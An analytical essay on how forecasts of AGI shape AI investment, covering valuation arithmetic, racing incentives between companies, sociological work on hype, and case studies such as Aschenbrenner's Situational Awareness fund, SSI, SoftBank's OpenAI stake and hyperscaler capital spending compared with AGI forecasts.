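Suppose a stake in an AI company would pay $10 trillion if AGI arrives and nothing if it doesn't. An investor who puts the chance at 10 percent expects a payoff of $1 trillion. If the investor requires a return of 15 percent a year and AGI is ten years off, the stake is worth $1 trillion divided by 1.15^10 today, or about $247 billion. If AGI is three years off, the stake is worth about $657 billion.

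In this example, only the date has changed; the investor's estimates of how likely AGI is and how much it will pay are the same. If AGI were still ten years off, the probability would have to rise from 10 percent to about 27 percent for the stake to be worth $657 billion. A founder who persuades investors that AGI will arrive seven years sooner therefore raises the valuation as much as one who nearly triples their confidence that it will arrive.

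The effect is stronger for investors who require high returns. At a required return of 30 percent a year, moving AGI's date from ten years away to three raises the value from $73 billion to $455 billion, more than sixfold. At 5 percent, the value rises by only about 40 percent. Venture capitalists should therefore care about dates more than cautious investors do. But part of the return venture capitalists require covers the risk of failure, so an investor who also multiplies by 10 percent may be counting some of that risk twice. Interest rates might also rise if everyone expected AGI soon, which would cancel some of the gain.

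### Why such sums are hard to refute

Nobody knows the payoff from AGI, its probability or its date, so an investor can usually find values that justify the price. If a stake costs $500 billion and AGI is five years away, a buyer who wants a return of 15 percent a year needs an expected payoff of about $1 trillion. That could be a 10 percent chance of $10 trillion, a 5 percent chance of $20 trillion or a 1 percent chance of $100 trillion. If a sceptic persuades the buyer to lower the probability from 10 percent to 5, the buyer can still justify the price by doubling the assumed payoff.

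An investor who gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years thinks it probably won't, so its failure to arrive doesn't prove bad judgement. If the three years pass without AGI and the investor makes the same forecast again, the stake is again worth $657 billion by the same calculation.

A sceptic can use the same formula, enter a probability of 0.1 percent and get less than $7 billion. Arguing about the probability is rarely productive because there is so little to check it against. It's more useful to ask what the formula leaves out. An AI company may have to sell many new shares before it reaches AGI. If it doubles the number of shares, an early investor who buys none of the new ones will own half as large a fraction of the company, and the $10 trillion becomes $5 trillion. Competition could also force the company to pass most of AGI's benefits on to its customers. Investors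 can at least look for evidence on these points in the company's spending plans and its rivals' prices.

### Fear of losing to a rival

A company may spend heavily on AGI even if it expects no new profit from it. Suppose two companies each own a business worth $2 trillion and can each spend $150 billion trying to build AGI. If at least one of them spends, there is a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives. If only one company has AGI, it takes over the other's business, but if both have it, each keeps its own.

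If the rival spends, a company that holds back has an expected loss of $400 billion (20 percent of $2 trillion), so it is better off spending the $150 billion. If the rival holds back, spending brings an expected gain of $400 billion, so the company is again better off spending. Both companies therefore spend, and each ends up $150 billion poorer than if neither had. But if they put the chance of AGI at 5 percent, the expected loss or gain is only $100 billion, and neither has a reason to spend. They start spending only once they think the chance is above 7.5 percent.

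The predicted date matters because data centres take time to build. Cahn's *AI in 2026* puts the average construction time of an AI data centre at roughly two years. A company that expects AGI in ten years can watch its rivals before committing, but one that expects it in three has about a year to decide. Land, power and labour are also scarce, and Buteau's *Lessons from David Cahn* quotes an earlier essay in which Cahn warned that if a company doesn't secure them now, someone else will.

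*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AGI mathematically as an option, a chance to invest now or later. Waiting is normally valuable because a company may learn more before it commits its money, but it is less valuable when a rival could take nearly the whole payoff. The model also includes a risk of catastrophe that everyone shares, so a cautious company can still suffer from a disaster that a reckless one causes. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", companies invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to be worse off.

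This result depends on the winner taking almost everything, and the suicide region would disappear if the winner had to share enough of the prize. So far the leaders in AI have stayed close together. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models on the same day in February 2026. If a rival can copy AGI within months, a company loses much less by coming second. The level of danger matters too, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies keep racing if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. A forecast that warns of a high risk of disaster could therefore slow the race, even though one that only promises a large prize would speed it up.

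Companies act on what they expect to gain from AGI, and those expectations may be wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) assumes that AI leaders think winning the race amounts to deciding humanity's fate, and infers that rivalry raises research spending. That is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody can observe the same industry without the rivalry. Ordinary competition can also make companies afraid of falling behind. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, quotes the view that the risk of underinvesting is "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", which a cloud company could hold without any opinion about AGI.

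### Expectations that help to fulfil themselves

A forecast of AGI can also make itself more likely to come true. If a founder's prediction persuades investors to fund the company, it can buy more chips and hire more researchers. If its models then improve, the prediction looks more credible the next time the company raises money. Sociologists call such a forecast performative because it helps bring about the future it describes. This works only if the remaining technical problems can be solved with more money.

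A shared forecast can also coordinate people who never meet. An electricity company may not want to build a power station for data centres that don't exist, and developers don't want to build data centres without electricity. If they both expect AI to grow, they can both start building. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* gives an example from the early internet. Internet providers and search engines made online shops more worthwhile, and the shops encouraged businesses funded by advertising. These businesses produced more free content, which gave people more reason to pay for an internet connection.

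Van Lente's central claim in his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), is that promises turn into requirements. Once people have organised their plans around a promise, they start to demand the work that would fulfil it. He studied a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

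In *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, Borup and Konrad (2004) describe how expectations lead to funded projects. People begin with a vague picture of what a technology might do, then name more specific functions it should have, and then fund a project to develop them. Repeating these steps may narrow the gap between promise and reality, but doesn't always. They also describe a cycle of hype and disappointment, in which expectations grow and then lose their influence on what people do, sometimes suddenly. Expectations can recover afterwards, in much the same form or a new one.

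According to a later paper on AGI, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006), a journal editorial on this field, argues that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael think promises matter most when a technology hasn't yet shown its practical value and needs continuing investment. That describes AGI better than it describes today's chatbots and coding agents, which already have paying customers. Case studies like van Lente's can trace how a promise led to funding in one laboratory, but they can't show what share of AI investment comes from predictions of AGI.

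Expecting AGI can also hinder its development. Cahn argues in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that the rush to build ever larger language models may make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years. AI companies pay so well that researchers leave PhD programmes, and then reward them for results within one to three years. Office politics favours fashionable ideas. If AGI needs a scientific breakthrough and not just better engineering, the researchers who might have made that breakthrough will have been working on something else.

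### "Deep hype" and the essays of founders

Two recent papers apply the sociology of expectations to AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves uses statements and documents from AGI's promoters to develop the idea of "deep hype". Ordinary hype usually surrounds a particular breakthrough or product and fades fairly soon, but deep hype lasts much longer because it promises a transformed civilisation without giving a date when anyone could check the promise.

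The paper sorts the uncertainties that sustain deep hype into nine kinds. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Vagueness helps a promoter because a manufacturer, a general and a doctor can each imagine the AGI they want. It also makes failure easier to survive, because the promoter has much more room to change the promise than the maker of a narrowly defined product such as insulin.

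Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI's promoters benefit from presenting it as both near and far away. Its nearness gives people a reason to invest now, and an uncertain date keeps promoters from being held to it. This argument fits Son's prediction of AI ten thousand times smarter than people better than it fits Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, which can soon be checked. Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that changes in timelines often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds.

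Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines just two texts, both from autumn 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about ten thousand. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that asks how a text's wording and omissions give its author authority. He finds four moves in both essays:

- The author keeps a distance from AI hype and then makes sweeping promises. Amodei complains about AI leaders who sound like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
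- AGI appears as the next stage of history. Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
- The author admits that there are risks, but the admission changes nothing in the conclusion.
- The company seems indispensable to the future, though neither essay discusses its competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett argues that rivals with such different styles would be unlikely to write the same way purely by choice, so the pattern must come at least partly from their companies' positions. Two essays of the same type are limited evidence for this, and he grants that imitation or shared market pressure may have contributed. He also considers a more cynical reading, that talk of inevitability simply keeps valuations high. He calls it "not wrong" but incomplete, because he thinks the essays also help create the authority their writers claim.

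Both papers interpret texts, and neither measures an effect on investment. Barkett says his method can't show whether readers were persuaded. Belsunces Gonçalves treats OpenAI's record $40 billion funding round as a sign of what AGI hype can do. The round fits that theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that investors saw how fast ChatGPT was growing and wanted a share.

### Does the spending need AGI?

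In October 2025 Cahn wrote that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments that companies were proposing for the coming decade. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were increasingly concentrating on getting customers to use existing AI. But he thought only a pursuit of AGI could explain how much Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were spending in a building boom that relied on debt. In his view, the probability of AGI implied by data-centre spending was rising while the probability that scientists would give was falling.

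The first curve is harder to draw than Cahn suggests, because it depends on what the data centres would earn without AGI. Suppose a group of them costs $1 trillion and would earn an extra $6 trillion, in today's money, if AGI arrived. If ordinary AI services would earn back $400 billion of the cost, the expected earnings from AGI have to cover the other $600 billion, so investors need to think AGI has at least a 10 percent chance of arriving. If ordinary services would earn back $900 billion, a chance of less than 2 percent is enough.

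Cahn's critics mostly disagree with him about those ordinary earnings. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told the *Guardian* (Milmo, 2026, *‘We could hit a wall’*) that "you don't have to believe in AGI" to think generative AI will change advertising, search and software. He considered the spending large but not outrageous compared with the $600 billion a year spent on extracting oil and gas. A reader of Cahn's essay imagined AI cutting the world's $55 trillion wage bill by 1 percent and raising its $110 trillion output by 3 percent, which would be worth almost $4 trillion a year. But AI companies would receive only what they could charge their customers, who might keep most of the gain.

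Cahn's second curve has also moved since he wrote. He relied on lengthening timelines and GPT-5's apparently modest progress, but forecasts shortened again in 2026 and GPT-5 turned out to be on the faster trend. In December 2025 he still thought AGI would come in the 2030s at the earliest, and warned that today's data centres might be out of date by then.

A month later two other Sequoia partners, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, declared in Sequoia Capital's *2026* that "AGI is here, now". They used what they called a functional definition, which AI agents that can work on a task for a long time already met. That definition satisfied Cahn's condition, but calling the agents AGI didn't increase anyone's revenue. The partners' advice to start-ups also differed little. Cahn expected the best start-ups to grow quickly by putting AI to use, and Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) reports that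 Grady told founders to exploit the gap between what models can do and what people use them for.

### Why back an ordinary start-up if AGI is near?

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, asked how an investor who thinks AGI is close can justify backing a start-up that will take five to ten years to pay off. The venture firm Founder Collective answered in *If AGI Is Coming, Why Invest in Anything?* that ordinary start-ups will still have plenty to do, partly because inventions take a long time to spread. Smartphones took a decade to reach 70 percent of Americans, and even if AI research stopped today, AI's full effects might take as long or longer to appear. The firm adds that energy shortages may soon hold AI back, and that people will still want to eat out, go on dates and watch live sport. It also sees an opening in the unsettled law on AI, because founders can take bold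 risks while established companies worry about regulators.

Founder Collective's example is Cruise, a self-driving car company it backed in 2014. General Motors bought Cruise two years later, but cars that could drive themselves anywhere were still out of reach almost a decade after that. The firm tells this story to show how slowly technology arrives. The story also shows that early investors can sell to a buyer who believes in a technology long before the technology works.

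If Founder Collective is right about adoption, the AI developers should be worth less too. In the $10 trillion example, if AGI arrives in three years but takes another ten to pay off, the stake is worth about $163 billion instead of $657 billion. But smartphones may be a poor guide to how quickly AGI would be adopted. People had to buy them one at a time, whereas an employer could rent an AI that uses a computer as a remote worker does, and change little else.

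Founder Collective also has an interest in its answer, since it invests in start-ups. *Why Most VCs Need AGI to Be Late*, a blog post by an AI company, argues that the whole venture industry has the same conflict of interest. The pension funds that back venture funds plan on steady returns in an economy that works roughly as it does now, so a fund manager can hardly tell them that the economy may change. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the industry's reassurances, though they may still be true.

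Other investors think near AGI would make most software companies worthless, because customers could have an AI write the programs they now rent. This threat can lower a company's value today even if its sales are still growing. For example, if a software company will earn $100 million in profit next year and its profits will grow 5 percent a year forever, an investor who requires a 10 percent annual return would pay $2 billion for it. Only about $415 million of that comes from the first five years of profits. An investor who expects AI to destroy the business after that would pay only the $415 million, nearly four-fifths less.

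Brad Gerstner, who founded the investment firm Altimeter, argued in February 2026 that software shares had fallen because investors could no longer tell what the companies would be worth in the long run, not because of poor results, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Greenberg (2026), in *Is software really dead?*, reports that at least one venture firm has stopped investing in software altogether. Alex Immerman and Santiago Rodriguez of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz take the opposite view in *Good news* (2026) and describe the industry as having a panic attack. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?* objects that the gloomy forecast assumes a world without friction, which is much the same point as Founder Collective's. The fear doesn't require AGI, since a coding agent that makes software cheap to copy would be enough.

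### Which dates matter to a ten-year fund

A venture fund that opened in 2026 will choose most of its companies by about 2030 and has to sell its shares by the mid-2030s. If forecasts of AGI move from 2060 to 2050, almost nothing changes for the fund. A move from 2040 to 2033 matters much more, because AGI would arrive while the fund still owned its shares. A move from 2030 to 2027 could hurt the fund, since share prices might jump before it had invested most of its money.

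If AGI is due after the fund closes, the fund's profit depends on what other people believe when it sells. With AGI fifteen years away, the stake from the earlier example is worth about $123 billion. Ten years later, a buyer who still gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving on schedule would pay about $497 billion, because it is then only five years away, and the fund would earn its 15 percent a year. A buyer who gives it only a 5 percent chance would pay half as much, and the fund would earn about 7 percent a year, even if AGI later arrived on time.

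## How much AI funding can be traced to expectations of AGI?

Investors rarely publish their reasons, and those who do usually have more than one. A good test of whether an AI investment depended on expectations of AGI is whether the investor would still have made it after learning that AGI was thirty years away. A few well-known investments probably wouldn't have been made. It is much less clear whether the largest cloud companies would still spend the hundreds of billions of dollars they now spend each year.

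### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner is close to a pure case of funding driven by expectations of AGI, because he published a forecast and then raised money to bet on it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, though according to The Decoder he said he had only shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. According to 龙's article for Chinese investors, *本轮牛市“最大神话”落幕*, the essay argues that AI will be able to do AI research by itself by 2027, that superintelligence will follow, and that all this will require an explosive expansion of chips, memory, data centres and electricity.

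The argument ended with advice on what to buy. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, with about $225 million. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists among its backers the Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. One investor in the fund told Fortune (2025) that Aschenbrenner explained his strategy by saying AGI would be "so impactful to the global economy". He mostly bought shares in companies that supply AI developers, such as CoreWeave, the memory maker SK Hynix and the power company Bloom Energy. He also bet that software companies' shares would fall.

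The fund had $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025). It reported a 439 percent return for the first half of 2026. Stanciuc says its assets passed $20 billion, while The Decoder cites a CNBC figure of $45 billion at the peak, managed by a firm with eight employees. The higher figure may include borrowed money.

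The fund reportedly had leverage of about four to one. If that means it held $4 of investments for every $1 of its investors' money, a 17 percent fall in those investments would wipe out about two-thirds of that money. In July 2026 the AI infrastructure shares it owned fell sharply, and the software shares it had bet against rose. Its banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell nearly all its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund.

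Accounts of Situational Awareness's losses agree on the percentage but not on the dollar amount. Calcalist, citing Reuters, reports that a portfolio of roughly $16 billion lost 67 percent in July. The Free Press puts the loss at about $35 billion in two weeks, which matches the fall in assets from $45 billion to $10 billion reported in NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI*. Investors who had been in the fund since January were still up 88.5 percent at the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. That is consistent with a 439 percent gain followed by a 65 percent loss in the third quarter, which would turn $100 into about $189. These figures don't include October, when AI shares fell again.

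The fund's collapse is weak evidence about whether the essay's forecast was right. The forecast's 2027 deadline hasn't passed, and the fund could have collapsed in the same way even if AGI had been certain to arrive on time. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly rule gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, provided the bettor has the odds right. For a repeated even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, that size is 20 percent of the bettor's wealth each time. If the true chance is 55 percent, staking 20 percent produces no long-run growth, even though the bettor still wins more often than not. Someone who is a little too sure about AGI can likewise lose heavily by betting too much.

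The fund shows that an AGI forecast can attract investors, but it brought less funding to AI than the billions it managed at its peak suggest. Much of that sum came from rising share prices. When a fund buys CoreWeave shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the previous owner, not to CoreWeave. A higher share price makes it cheaper for a company to raise new money, but this funds AI less directly than paying for a data centre. The fund also held private investments, the largest of which was Anthropic before Anthropic sold shares to the public. In August, barely a week after the forced sale, Aschenbrenner was investing again, with a $400 million bet.

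### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only stated goal is to build safe superintelligence. It has no product and doesn't plan to sell any in the near future.

SSI's first investors included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, which joined a $1 billion round in September 2024 that valued the company at $5 billion. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), it reportedly raised another $2 billion in March 2025, and the data company PitchBook puts the total before the summer of 2026 at $7 billion. Little is public about the rounds that supplied more than half of that total. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) gives a valuation of $32 billion in July 2026. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*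 (2026) counts just over 50 employees, so investors valued a company without revenue at about $600 million per employee.

It's hard to justify that price without some expectation of superintelligence, but an investor could make money without it. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, and a large technology company might pay billions just to have Sutskever and his colleagues work on its own models. SSI's backers were evidently willing to pay for superintelligence, but their investment doesn't show that they thought it was near. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI able to learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away. A venture fund that invested in 2024 would have to close long before the end of that range.

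In July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced a "substantial" investment in SSI. Several newspapers reported that it was $5 billion. SSI said that its research was now "worth scaling" and that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Nvidia says it invested after looking closely at SSI's secret research, which is some evidence that the research impressed a well-informed investor.

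Nvidia also had a more ordinary reason to invest. Globes expects SSI to spend much of the money on Nvidia's processors. Suppose SSI spends all $5 billion that way and the chips cost Nvidia $1.5 billion to make. If Nvidia couldn't have sold them to anyone else, its stake in SSI effectively costs $1.5 billion. If other customers would have bought the same chips, Nvidia gives up $5 billion in sales to them, and the stake costs the full $5 billion. Chips were scarce in 2026, so the deal was probably closer to the second case, though winning a loyal customer may have been worth something.

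By late August, some of SSI's investors were pressing for progress towards a product, according to Globes. One of them, Gavin Baker, said the company's first language model would be out within days. No public launch seems to have followed, and after two years the investors' only gain is a higher valuation.

### SoftBank, OpenAI and Stargate

SoftBank's belief in AGI has led it to invest far more than the backers of either Situational Awareness or SSI have. In March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion of that to come from other investors. It paid the last of its own $30 billion in December. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which brings its total commitment, including some earlier purchases, to more than $60 billion.

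Few heads of large companies have tied so much money to a forecast of artificial superintelligence as openly as Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder. In June 2024 he told shareholders that he thought he was born to bring it about. A year later he said he was "all in" on OpenAI and wanted SoftBank to be the leading provider of platforms for superintelligence within ten years.

Son might have made a very large bet on OpenAI even without expecting AGI soon. He has a long history of such bets, and before the AI boom SoftBank lost more than $10 billion on WeWork, which sublet offices. OpenAI's ChatGPT was also one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history when he invested. If Son had believed that AGI was thirty years away, he might have bought a smaller stake because of ChatGPT, but it's hard to imagine him selling other good investments to pay for it, as he did in 2025.

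SoftBank's investment in OpenAI has done well on paper. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in the March 2025 round and at $730 billion, before the new money, in the February 2026 round, which raised SoftBank's profits. But SoftBank was one of the three investors that agreed to the higher price, along with Amazon and Nvidia, so it helped to raise the value of shares it already owned. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to OpenAI. A sale of OpenAI shares to investors with no such connections would be a better test of what SoftBank's stake is worth.

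Stargate, the data-centre plan that Son and Altman announced in January 2025, has a larger headline figure but is weaker evidence. The partners said they would spend $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. That August, SoftBank's finance chief admitted that the project was taking longer than expected. In September, OpenAI said that its planned sites represented more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Much of that was Oracle's spending on data centres that OpenAI had agreed to rent, and Oracle had to borrow heavily for it. The $500 billion is therefore a target rather than a sum that Son staked on AGI, and reaching it depends on lenders and suppliers, many of whom have said nothing about when AGI will arrive.

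SoftBank's commitments to OpenAI and all the money raised by SSI come to a little over $70 billion. These two explicit bets on AGI equal roughly 7 percent of the capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet, which spent about $414 billion in 2025 and planned about $650 billion for 2026. The full amount invested because of expectations of AGI may be larger, since other investors in OpenAI and Anthropic may share Son's view. Adding the $70 billion to the capital expenditure could count some money twice, because OpenAI pays cloud companies for computing power, and SoftBank's money can later help pay for a data centre that Microsoft has already counted.

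### Is hyperscaler spending an implicit forecast?

Sarma and colleagues suggest in their RAND review of AGI forecasting that the hyperscalers' budgets can be read as a forecast, because a company that spends tens of billions of dollars has more to lose by being wrong than one that only makes predictions. They put the companies' AI infrastructure spending at more than $300 billion a year, and compare it with the roughly $500 million that Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received over a decade.

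The comparison with Cyc exaggerates how exceptional the current boom is. Cyc was one research project, while the recent figure covers buildings and chips at several of the world's richest companies, and some of those buildings and chips serve ordinary cloud customers. A comparison with the whole AI industry of the late 1980s, which was worth billions of dollars a year, would give a smaller but still large ratio. It's reasonable to infer from this spending that the companies expect AI to be very important, but inferring that they expect AGI takes a further step.

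Sarma and colleagues themselves raise three problems with that step. The companies that spend the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about timelines, so their spending isn't independent evidence for those claims. They may also be spending because they fear a rival will reach AGI first. And a handful of cash-rich companies may have few other investments that look as attractive. The review's summary gives these problems too little weight when it lists capital investment among the inputs that carry "genuine predictive signal", on the grounds that it reflects informed bets.

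Meta comes closest to confirming that a timeline affects its budget. On a call with investors in October 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five to seven years or longer. He thought Meta should build capacity early to prepare for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, Meta could use the extra computers to improve its existing business and, in the worst case, pause building. By this account, some of Meta's spending depends directly on the chance that superintelligence arrives early, although Zuckerberg didn't say how much. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025, and even a fifth of that would exceed all the money SSI has raised.

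Zuckerberg's plan also shows why it's hard to infer a probability from a budget. Suppose Meta spends an extra $20 billion on computers a year early. Having them early would be worth $100 billion if superintelligence came soon, but Meta would lose $4 billion if it came late, because the computers would age before Meta fully used them. The extra spending would make sense if the chance of superintelligence coming soon were above about 4 percent, so an investor who saw only the $20 billion couldn't tell whether Zuckerberg put that chance at 5 percent or 95 percent.

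Other cloud companies mostly point to customers who are waiting for computing power. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion of unfulfilled commercial contracts, which is strong evidence of demand. But about 45 percent of that (roughly $280 billion) came from OpenAI, whose annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion. OpenAI could pay only if its sales kept growing very quickly or its investors kept putting in money, and some of those investors, such as SoftBank, invested because they expected AGI. Microsoft can therefore sincerely say that it is responding to demand, but some of that demand could disappear if others stop believing in AGI.

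Some direct evidence also suggests that fear of falling behind motivates AI spending. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that being too slow was the greater risk. But a company might build the same data centre whether it feared a rival's better chatbot or a rival's superintelligence, so the spending alone doesn't show that it expects AGI.

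The lack of better uses for cash was a more convincing explanation for AI spending in 2024 than in 2026. The largest technology companies had more profit than they could easily invest, and regulators made big acquisitions difficult. A company with idle cash might well build data centres on a modest hope of success, but it has less reason to borrow for them. By late 2025 several of these companies were borrowing heavily, so they evidently expected returns high enough to cover the interest.

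An executive could approve this spending on the strength of recent growth in AI revenue, without considering AGI. The four companies' capital expenditure for 2024 to 2026 will total about $1.3 trillion if they keep to their plans. Spread over five years of use, that is about $260 billion a year, before electricity and staff. Generative AI revenue was about $175 billion a year in June 2026, according to the estimate Epoch AI cited. The comparison is rough, because some of the spending goes on Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and AI also earns money indirectly by improving advertisements. But AI revenue probably has to keep growing for the spending to pay off, though not nearly as fast as in 2025, when the revenue of three leading developers rose almost fivefold. Still, someone who expects such growth to continue for many years probably expects AI to take over a great deal of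 people's work, and at some point that becomes hard to distinguish from expecting AGI.

Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, as an earlier forecast that changed what people did. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve. The industry planned its technology around the trend. AGI timelines may work in a similar way, but chipmakers could check every couple of years whether they were on schedule, and no such check exists for AGI. Sarma and colleagues give no measure of how much funding AGI forecasts bring in.

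### Did the money follow the forecasts?

During 2025, forecasters pushed back their predicted dates for AGI after disappointment with reasoning models. If the expectation of near-term AGI was driving investment, investment should then have slowed. The table compares Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast with the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The spending figures come from the companies' quarterly results and include equipment that Microsoft and Meta acquired through long leases.

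| Quarter | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 2027 | $48 billion |
| April–June 2024 | 2027 | $58 billion |
| July–September 2024 | 2027 | $65 billion |
| October–December 2024 | 2027 | $80 billion |
| January–March 2025 | 2027, then 2028 | $77 billion |
| April–June 2025 | 2028 | $96 billion |
| July–September 2025 | End of 2029 | $113 billion |
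| October–December 2025 | 2030 | $127 billion |

Spending rose by about 65 percent between the first and last quarters of 2025, while Kokotajlo's median forecast moved two to three years later and the Metaculus median moved even further. Spending fell only in the first quarter of 2025, when forecasts were near their earliest.

The wait for AGI implied by the Metaculus median grew from five years and two months in February 2025 to seven years and ten months in January 2026. For an investor who wants a 15 percent annual return and cares only about a payoff on the forecast date, the extra wait cuts the value of the investment by about 31 percent, which gives a rough size for the slowdown predicted by the strongest version of the AGI explanation. Instead, in late January and early February 2026, when the Metaculus median was at its latest, the four companies announced the plans that implied spending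 about $650 billion for the year, nearly 60 percent more than in 2025.

Venture funding followed a similar pattern if the largest deal is excluded. The data company Crunchbase counted about $60 billion of investment in AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, $40 billion in the second and $45 billion in the third. The first figure includes all of OpenAI's $40 billion round, although SoftBank paid most of its share months later. Without that round, funding doubled from $20 billion in the first quarter to $40 billion in the second, then rose again in the third. In the first quarter of 2026 it reached $242 billion, half of it for OpenAI. Investors had negotiated many of those deals over the winter, before AGI forecasts had shortened much.

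Revenue fits the growth in AI investment in 2025 better than AGI forecasts do, because revenue also grew strongly that year, while AGI came to seem further away. Anthropic, for example, was valued at $183 billion in September 2025, when its annualised revenue was a little over $5 billion, and at $380 billion in February 2026, when its revenue was $14 billion. Its valuation therefore fell from about 37 times revenue to 27 times. If the valuation had risen only because investors were more excited about AGI, this multiple should have risen too. The fall could mean that they had become less excited, but multiples also tend to fall as a young company grows, because less of its growth is still ahead.

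The test has serious limits because it covers only eight quarters and one period in which forecast timelines clearly lengthened. Spending rose almost without interruption, so almost anything else that rose during those two years would appear to explain it. Better models may also have caused both the revenue and the investment, which would make revenue look more important than it was.

The time it takes to build data centres also makes funding hard to trace to expectations of AGI, because companies may have been paying in late 2025 for decisions they made when forecasters expected AGI sooner. This lag can't fully explain the spending, since chips cost more than buildings and companies can cut chip orders sooner. Microsoft said that about two-thirds of its capital expenditure in the last quarter of 2025 went on short-lived equipment, mainly chips. Companies also made new decisions when they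 planned their 2026 spending, although managers might reasonably have ignored a few months of later forecasts.

Perhaps the most important limit is that investors may not follow Metaculus or Kokotajlo. If they listen to founders, they had no lengthening of timelines to react to, because Altman's best-known dates have only moved earlier. The test therefore counts against the idea that funding follows general sentiment about AGI, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Altman had announced in late 2025 that AGI was fifteen years away.

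Events in the rest of 2026 don't help much to separate the three explanations for funding: AGI, revenue and rivalry. AGI forecasts shortened from the spring onwards, revenue kept growing, and companies kept borrowing to build. We would expect roughly this under any of the three.

### What the money displaces

AI took about 80 percent of the world's venture funding in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase, up from just over 50 percent a year earlier. AI doesn't seem to have drawn money away from other start-ups, whose funding rose from about $53 billion to about $58 billion over the same period. Most of the extra money for AI apparently came from new sources, such as Amazon and Nvidia, rather than from funds that would otherwise have backed, for example, a drug company. Other start-ups might have raised more if AI had been less fashionable, but there's no way to observe that.

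The crowding is clearer within AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's AI company xAI and the self-driving car company Waymo raised a total of $188 billion in that quarter, while all other AI companies raised about $54 billion. Yann LeCun's company, which is trying an alternative to large language models, raised about $1 billion, which is a lot for a new company but less than a hundredth of what OpenAI raised. If LeCun is right about the limits of today's models, most of the money is going to the wrong approach.

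SoftBank is a rare case in which we can see what an investor gave up to fund AI. In 2025 it sold its remaining shares in Nvidia for $5.8 billion and more than $9 billion of shares in the phone company T-Mobile, partly to pay for its AI investments. It also began cutting nearly a fifth of the staff of its Vision Fund, which had backed hundreds of start-ups, to concentrate on larger AI projects. The share sales took no money from Nvidia or T-Mobile, because other investors bought the shares, but founders whom the Vision Fund would otherwise have backed may have lost funding.

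The cost to the hyperscalers of building data centres depends on why they are spending. If they have few better investments, they give up little, and shareholders mainly lose cash that the companies could have paid out to them. If they are spending because they fear rivals, the money might have earned more elsewhere.

### The Bank of England's warning

Borrowing to fund AI spreads the risk to people who never chose to bet on AGI. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026). That is nearly half of what the four biggest spenders planned to invest that year, though companies also issue bonds to repay old debts.

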